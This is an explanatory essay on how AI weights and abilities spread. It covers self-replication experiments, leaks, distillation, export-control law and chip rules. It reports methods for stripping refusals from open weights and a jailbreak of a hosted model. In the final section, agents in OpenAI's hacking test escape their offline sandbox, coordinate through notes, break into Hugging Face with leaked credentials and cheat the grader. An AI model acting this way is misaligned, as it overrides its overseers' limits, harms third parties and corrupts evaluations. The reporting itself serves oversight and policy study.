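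As in Palisade's study, every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran software that actively defended against attacks. A real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. The 61.8% therefore measures how well the worm exploited weaknesses that were certain to be there, and is a poor estimate of how far it would spread through a company's network.

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. In one experiment, they split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-word page would take nearly half an hour.

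A separate test of copying used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

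Together, the two experiments do not show that a model can spread through household devices. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) explains that GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitation devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The devices also required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux software project, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and told them to spread. He argued that the experiment was set up to succeed and still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed.

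Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their warning depends on a forecast, which they call a rough estimate, that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. They expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days, far more slowly than an ordinary worm can spread. But a government could not shut down such a system by controlling data centres, because it would have to reach the television boxes in people's homes, including those in other countries.

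## How models and their abilities have already spread

Outside the laboratory, people have done the copying. They have leaked weights, published them, and trained new models on the answers of existing ones.

### Leaks and thefts

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and BitTorrent users began sharing them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove those on people's own computers. By mid-March, a programmer had released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists LLaMA first in a timeline of key open-weight models, although Meta had not meant to publish the weights. The entry links to a copy of the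 largest version that someone other than Meta uploaded to Hugging Face.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the same site. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a quantised version of an older Mistral model. In both leaks, outsiders already had copies of the weights, so nobody had to break into the developers' servers. A developer that shares its weights with trusted recipients depends on the security and goodwill of every one of them.

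Much less public information exists about weights that developers keep private. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft. In the most prominent accusation since then, US agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese companies were collecting the answers of American models.

People have stolen other AI secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, the engineer uploaded more than 500 files, mostly about Google's chips and data centres, to a personal account over about a year from May 2022. Google did not discover the uploads until December 2023.

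If a single employee could go unnoticed for that long, a lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model. If one theft in ten became public, three thefts would have a 73% chance of all staying secret, and ten would have a 35% chance. If half became public, the chance for three thefts would fall to about 13%. RAND's interviews with national security experts suggest that the lower rate is more accurate for thefts by well-resourced states, which have strong reasons to keep their use of a stolen model secret. Frequent theft by people who want to publish the models looks unlikely, because the copies would appear online, as LLaMA and Miqu did.

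### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot add a filter to the downloaded copies or count them, because they run without contacting the developer. Governments also have few ways to restrict these copies, since US export controls have generally exempted published weights.

The safeguards built into a model's weights offer little protection. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, after it has learned most of what it knows. This changes how the model responds but removes little of its knowledge. Someone who has the weights can undo the refusals by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies, and a few hundred may be enough.

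Sometimes a model's new owner can stop it from refusing harmful requests without training it further. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended mostly on a single pattern of internal activity. When they edited the weights to suppress that pattern, the models answered most harmful requests and otherwise worked almost as well as before.

Some published models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks or with exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

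Moonshot tried to leave dangerous knowledge out of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on October 23, 2026. It published the weights on November 4. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering.

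The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it still succeeded about four times in five and, according to the company, outperformed its predecessor. This is not very surprising, since a model that can repair code can often find ways to break it.

Filtering training data should at least be harder to reverse than refusals, because the new owner has to teach the model something it never learned. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing text about biological threats from the training data of small models. The models still resisted learning the material after 10,000 steps of further training on such text. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with additional training. If the filter covered only the additional training, K3.1 Pro may have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

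Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This modest goal would still allow the company to publish weights with any hacking ability that a closed model already has, without the monitoring that a closed model's provider can do.

### What open release is good for

The permanence of downloaded weights worries governments but benefits many users. A company that has built its products on these weights can keep using them even if the developer withdraws the model, as Anthropic did with two of its hosted models in June 2026.

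Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes several projects that depend on owning a model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is an advocate of open technology, but its examples are concrete:

- A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.
- Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal.
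- A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and published its weights, data and code.

Open models are also cheap. In September 2026, Mozilla found one that cost 30% as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower on a general index of ability.

Speech recognition and plant diagnosis don't need a model anywhere near the frontier, so these projects support publishing small models more than publishing the largest ones. The case for publishing highly capable models is stronger in security and research. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations check and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* recounts how Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to analyse a break-in after hosted models refused. Researchers who study how models work internally, or how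 models might copy themselves, often need weights they can inspect and modify.

Attackers can use the same abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, another open-weight Chinese model, was given security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with the same model could identify the most urgent fixes, but would still have to get them to users before an attacker struck.

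### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of published weights to another country depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

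The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and 52 days when it began offering hosted access to the model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The most capable published weights currently come mainly from China. A rule that kept American weights inside the United States would do nothing about the most capable weights that anyone can download.

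Other measurements give longer gaps:

| Measurement | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI's general index, average from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Eight tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published its four-month average in May 2026. The hacking figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Epoch AI researcher Barry found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model. The comparison of public and private tests comes from *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of about 110 results.

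Results on public and private tests probably differ partly because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on questions like the public ones. If open-weight developers do this more than others do, public tests make their models look closer to the frontier than they are on unfamiliar work. The general indexes may have the same weakness.

Estimates of how far a single model lags the frontier can vary with the method. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, 71 days behind the frontier at its release. The research firm SemiAnalysis judges that the same model only caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had offered to developers more than 16 months earlier. By SemiAnalysis's measure, open models then caught up with GPT-4o in about seven months, so the gap had narrowed considerably by the end of 2024.

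These figures also affect the value of slowing down a theft. By Raschka's measure, a thief who needed 200 days to copy a closed model's weights would end up with a worse model than one available for free. On the private tests, the stolen model would still be ahead by a month or more. The measurements all exclude unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lead of a laboratory's best internal model could be considerably longer.

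### Distillation across borders

Early in 2023, researchers at Stanford University showed that distillation could cheaply transfer some of a model's ability. For less than $600 in total, they generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, gave similar answers to the OpenAI model in a short comparison but was more prone to making things up.

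On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory named the companies and many of the models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

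| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, to create training data |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges since mid-2025 with 18 American models, to train Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Collection of models' written reasoning and data for further training, and attempts to manipulate Claude Code with hidden instructions |
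| StepFun | Collection of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The companies allegedly spread their requests over many fraudulent accounts, and over cloud services and resellers that removed information about who was asking. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic automatically switched to another. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to obtain reasoning the provider keeps hidden.

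The agencies accept that distillation is common in legitimate work, but they object to the scale and deception of these campaigns. They are more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web, and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Mao had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

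China's commerce ministry replied more fully in a statement reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless and distillation a normal and neutral technique, and pointed out that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The comparison with American companies is partly fair, but distilling a model whose weights are public is different from using false accounts to get around a provider's restrictions. The statement defends distillation in general and does not address the false accounts.

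The deeper disagreement is over how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, and say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. By the company's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model trained only by copying would not easily beat one of the leading American models, though it could copy from several. Both accounts could be partly true if distillation gave the company a better starting point for its own training.

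### Why a distilled copy is weaker, and why guarding the weights does not prevent it

A student model learns only from the answers it is trained on, so it learns little about how the teacher would handle subjects nobody asked it about. Providers also hide much of the reasoning behind an answer and refuse some requests. A developer that distils its own model can use the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word, but an outsider usually gets only the words the teacher produces.

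Distillation may transfer hacking ability poorly. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. If American providers block most requests for exploits, a distiller has few good examples to learn from. But K3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor on Moonshot's own test, even with the filtering, which suggests that a developer can close some of the gap with further training.

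In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said distilled abilities rest on "fragile foundations" and warned foreign developers not to rely on them. The larger gap on private tests fits this view but does not prove it, since a model can do badly on unfamiliar questions for many reasons. The US government also has an interest in discouraging companies from distilling.

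Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop distillation, which uses only the answers that the provider sends to its customers. A billion tokens of text, or about 750 million words, take up roughly 4.5 gigabytes. The 40-gigabyte daily limit would stretch the theft of a trillion-weight model to 50 days, but a billion tokens of answers could leave in less than three hours, and the limit would not distinguish them from answers sent to other customers.

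Providers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, looking for coordinated accounts and sharing what they find. The agencies also suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. None of this would stop a developer from buying conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to prevent than direct attacks.

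### What has crossed borders

Published weights and the outputs of hosted models have crossed borders freely, although providers can make it slower and more expensive to collect outputs in bulk. Together they have given developers abroad abilities that trail those of the best public closed models by between three and ten months, depending on the test, without anyone having to steal a closed model's weights.

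There is no confirmed public case of the newest closed weights reaching another country without the developer's consent. A secret theft may have happened, but the spread of abilities is not evidence of one, because publication, distillation and independent research can explain it. Models that developers use only internally are the most likely to have remained within one country. Outsiders can't download them or collect their answers, so a foreign rival would have to steal the weights, recruit someone who knows how the developer made them, or work out the methods independently.

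## What happened when governments tried to control weights by law

Developers that keep their best weights private mostly do so for commercial reasons, and governments have rarely ordered them to. The longest test of export law on something as easy to copy as weights took place in the 1990s, when the United States tried to keep strong encryption software within its borders.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

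Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the start of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which usually approved mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a key of that length in three and a half hours.

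In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that encrypted email far more strongly than the export rules allowed. Other people put it on the internet, and users abroad soon had copies. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

The law also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a cryptography textbook without a licence, but needed one for a floppy disk containing source code printed in the same book. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. In 1997 PGP's developers used this difference to export the source code of a new version as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

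Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, challenged the rules in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, but the State Department required a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and later that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but took care not to say that all software is speech.

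That opinion is famous but has no binding force. The appeals court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but that the government may still regulate what the code does if its reasons are strong enough.

By then the controls were also causing American companies to lose sales to foreign competitors. At the end of 1996, President Clinton took civilian encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. From January 2000, companies could export retail products of any strength to most countries after a single review, and anyone could post publicly available source code after notifying the government.

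The controls failed to keep PGP in the country, but they kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade. They also did damage at home. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Weights should be easier to contain than encryption was. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can recreate a leading model's weights that way. Printing the weights in books, as was done with encryption code, would not work either, because at 3 kilobytes a page, even the 500-gigabyte version of a trillion-weight model would fill more than 160 million pages.

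The free speech argument may be weaker too, since people don't read weights or write them to explain ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. Bernstein's case took four years to reach an appeals court, so a government that lost a similar case over weights might still have controlled them for as long as they were valuable.

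### What counts as exporting something intangible

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The main American rules for civilian items with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under these rules, emailing a controlled file to London is an export, just like shipping a crate there.

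An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled technical file in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Canada, because the engineer could carry the knowledge home and no inspection would detect it. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers technology and source code shared with foreigners, except permanent residents of the United States, whom it treats as Americans.

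A deemed export occurs only if someone "releases" the technology, which requires that a foreigner learn something about the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to it.

Once a developer has published software or technical information, making it available to everyone without restricting its further distribution, the regulations generally no longer apply to it. This exemption protects free expression, and requiring a licence to send someone a file that they can already download would achieve little.

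Oddly, the exemption makes the law stricter about sharing model weights privately than about publishing them. A developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign company, but not to post them where every foreign company can get them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has put model weights on its export control list only once. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required licences worldwide for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

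A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. A model that uses a trillion weights on every token would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The legal controls covered only the largest models and exempted any whose weights were published. A forum post, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, criticises this exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls.

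BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Its reason, quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Rozenshtein dates the withdrawal to Trump's return to office, but the entry for weights stayed on the list until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

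The control on weights was formally in place for 22 months, but no one had to obey it during that time. No leading closed weights are known to have left the country against their developer's wishes in those months, but that can't have been because of the rule.

### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong filters against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's filters, and the government learned of their report.

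Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes its central demand that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees.

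Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company privately that it needs a licence and takes effect at once. Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, Just Security notes, but it had never used one to shut out every foreigner.

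Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side in public. According to Rozenshtein's summary of that account, a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

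Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describing the jailbreak as narrow and essentially a matter of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also objected to suspending access, saying that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so the same standard applied to everyone would stop all new releases of leading models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

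Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. One of them was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick could not withdraw by sending a letter.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published an evaluation to compare it with. If the tests are right, most of the hacking ability that the order denied foreigners was available elsewhere. The order also stopped people from using Fable for everything else and took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

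The government relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to commit more staff and computing power to joint research. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

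The order quickly obtained these concessions, but it did not keep any weights in the country, because they had never left (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

### Whether a reply sent abroad is an export

If a user in Toronto asks Fable a question, only the answer leaves the United States. Lutnick's letter treated sending that answer as an export of the model, or at least as something that required the same licence.

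BIS had taken the opposite view for years. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power. It had not become law as of June.

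The government could reply by pointing to distillation. If a foreign company can collect enough of a model's answers to train a similar model, then access to those answers might amount to a release of the technology behind them. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work out the source code from object code with effort, but the rules explicitly exclude object code from deemed exports. It's hard to see why laborious extraction should count for a model when it doesn't count for an ordinary program.

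Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which the regulations control individual answers from the model. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model writes working code for a cyberattack and sends it abroad, that code might qualify, just as it would if an engineer had emailed it. This is more convincing than treating every reply as an export, but it would not justify the June order, because Lutnick restricted the whole model, including answers that contain no controlled technology, such as recipes.

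The provisions Lutnick cited also fit a worldwide ban poorly. One concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Japanese. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that this second provision requires. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. Kessler said at the July hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

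Anthropic might have defended itself under the exemption for published material, an argument Harvard Law Review calls plausible. That argument seems doubtful for Fable, because hundreds of millions of people could use the model but none could download it.

The critics have the stronger argument under the existing regulations, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who used Fable, sued on June 23. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government's weak legal position made no practical difference in June because Anthropic obeyed within hours. At the July hearing, Kessler warned that BIS could also restrict other companies' models if those companies did not follow the government's voluntary process for sharing new models before release,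 according to S&P Global.

### Controlling chips and computing services instead

Because weights are easy to copy, many proposals aim to control the machines that run them. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and a chip can't be copied like a file. This makes chips an obvious candidate for the chokepoints that Khawam recommends.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Chinese companies could also get around the restrictions by renting chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and using them over the internet without importing them.

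BIS tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies operating in those five countries are largely exempt.

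The rule avoids the legal difficulty of the Anthropic order. Physically shipping a chip to Malaysia is clearly an export, so BIS can attach conditions about who will use it. For data centres that already have their chips, BIS relies more on a threat. Those that serve such companies above the threshold must get a licence by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

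"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company could rent around 760 of them before the rule applied. That has very different consequences for training a model and for running one:

| Task | What 760 H200 chips could do |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 10^26 operations | Finish in more than ten years, at 40% of the chips' top speed in 16-bit arithmetic |
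| Run a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight | Run 95 copies at once, with eight chips each |

The threshold seriously hinders a company that wants to train a leading model abroad, but it barely hinders a spy agency that wants to run a stolen one. A company could also try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, but running a model, unlike training one, doesn't require the sites to be linked.

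The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. The Chinese companies accused of distilling American models allegedly used resellers that hid their identities, and resellers could hide the identities of chip renters in the same way. Some buyers get the chips themselves instead of renting them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites the research firm's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. At about 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of a server, that would be roughly a million chips of the H200's generation.

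Another gap is inside the United States, because a chip in an American data centre has not been exported. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in such data centres under both Biden and Trump. A Chinese developer can therefore rent chips in the United States without the licence it may need to rent them in Malaysia, although the US government could inspect an American data centre or order it to stop renting them out.

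BIS has limited means to enforce these controls. In 2026 it asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. By July it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from a Washington research centre cited by S&P Global.

Companies that intend to obey the rule are already changing their plans. By December 5, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule took effect. The firm expects Chinese developers to train more of their models in China and run them abroad. If so, the rule may slow the training of new Chinese models, but it will do much less to limit where existing ones can run.

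### Whom each control binds

The table distinguishes between a company that intends to obey the law, a thief who already has a copy of a closed model, and someone who has downloaded public weights.

| Control | Law-abiding company | Thief with a copy | Anyone with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to send closed weights abroad | Needs permission for each transfer | Risks a further criminal charge, if within reach of the law | Exempt |
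| Licence for foreign users of a hosted model | May have to cut off access within hours | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Licence to export chips | Cannot sell to some customers | Needs smuggled, rented or older chips for large-scale use | The same as for a thief |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Must check who is renting its chips | Can run private copies below the threshold | The same as for a thief |

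Stealing weights is already a crime, so requiring an export licence adds little deterrence. The requirement may deter an employee who lives in the United States and could go to prison there, but it would hardly deter a foreign intelligence officer. A law that required developers to guard their weights better could do more to prevent theft.

The decision that matters for public weights is whether to publish them. American law generally leaves that decision to the developer and has little power over the Chinese companies that publish the most capable weights. China's government has more power over those companies. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI, which raised fears that it would stop them from publishing their models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal to mean that Beijing could restrict the flow of models, not that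 it is doing so now. If it did, foreigners who had already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have it.

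## Who was harmed in the AI incidents of 2026

Export controls on weights would have made no difference to the AI incidents of 2026. The models broke into other people's systems over the internet, and no developer has reported that any weights left its servers. Most of the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, for which developers or outside testers had switched off some safeguards to see how much a model could do. But the incidents are relevant to the claim that a runaway system harms its creators first.

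### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Its models had never solved 198 of them. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but all could use an internal service that supplied software packages. During training runs in May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another on this service, and some had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but that the leaders who handled the first security incident in July did not realise how significant it was.

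OpenAI's own network suffered the first serious damage. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call responders said there was no need to stop the test. By July 4 the agents were using the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked some of the routes they had used and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents regained internet access a day later, according to OpenAI's technical report.

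Agents stuck on the exercises guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might have the answers. On July 10, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the public internet and shared them with the others. Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers. Within 13 hours of first running commands on one machine, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

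METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reviewed the incident and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found its answer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

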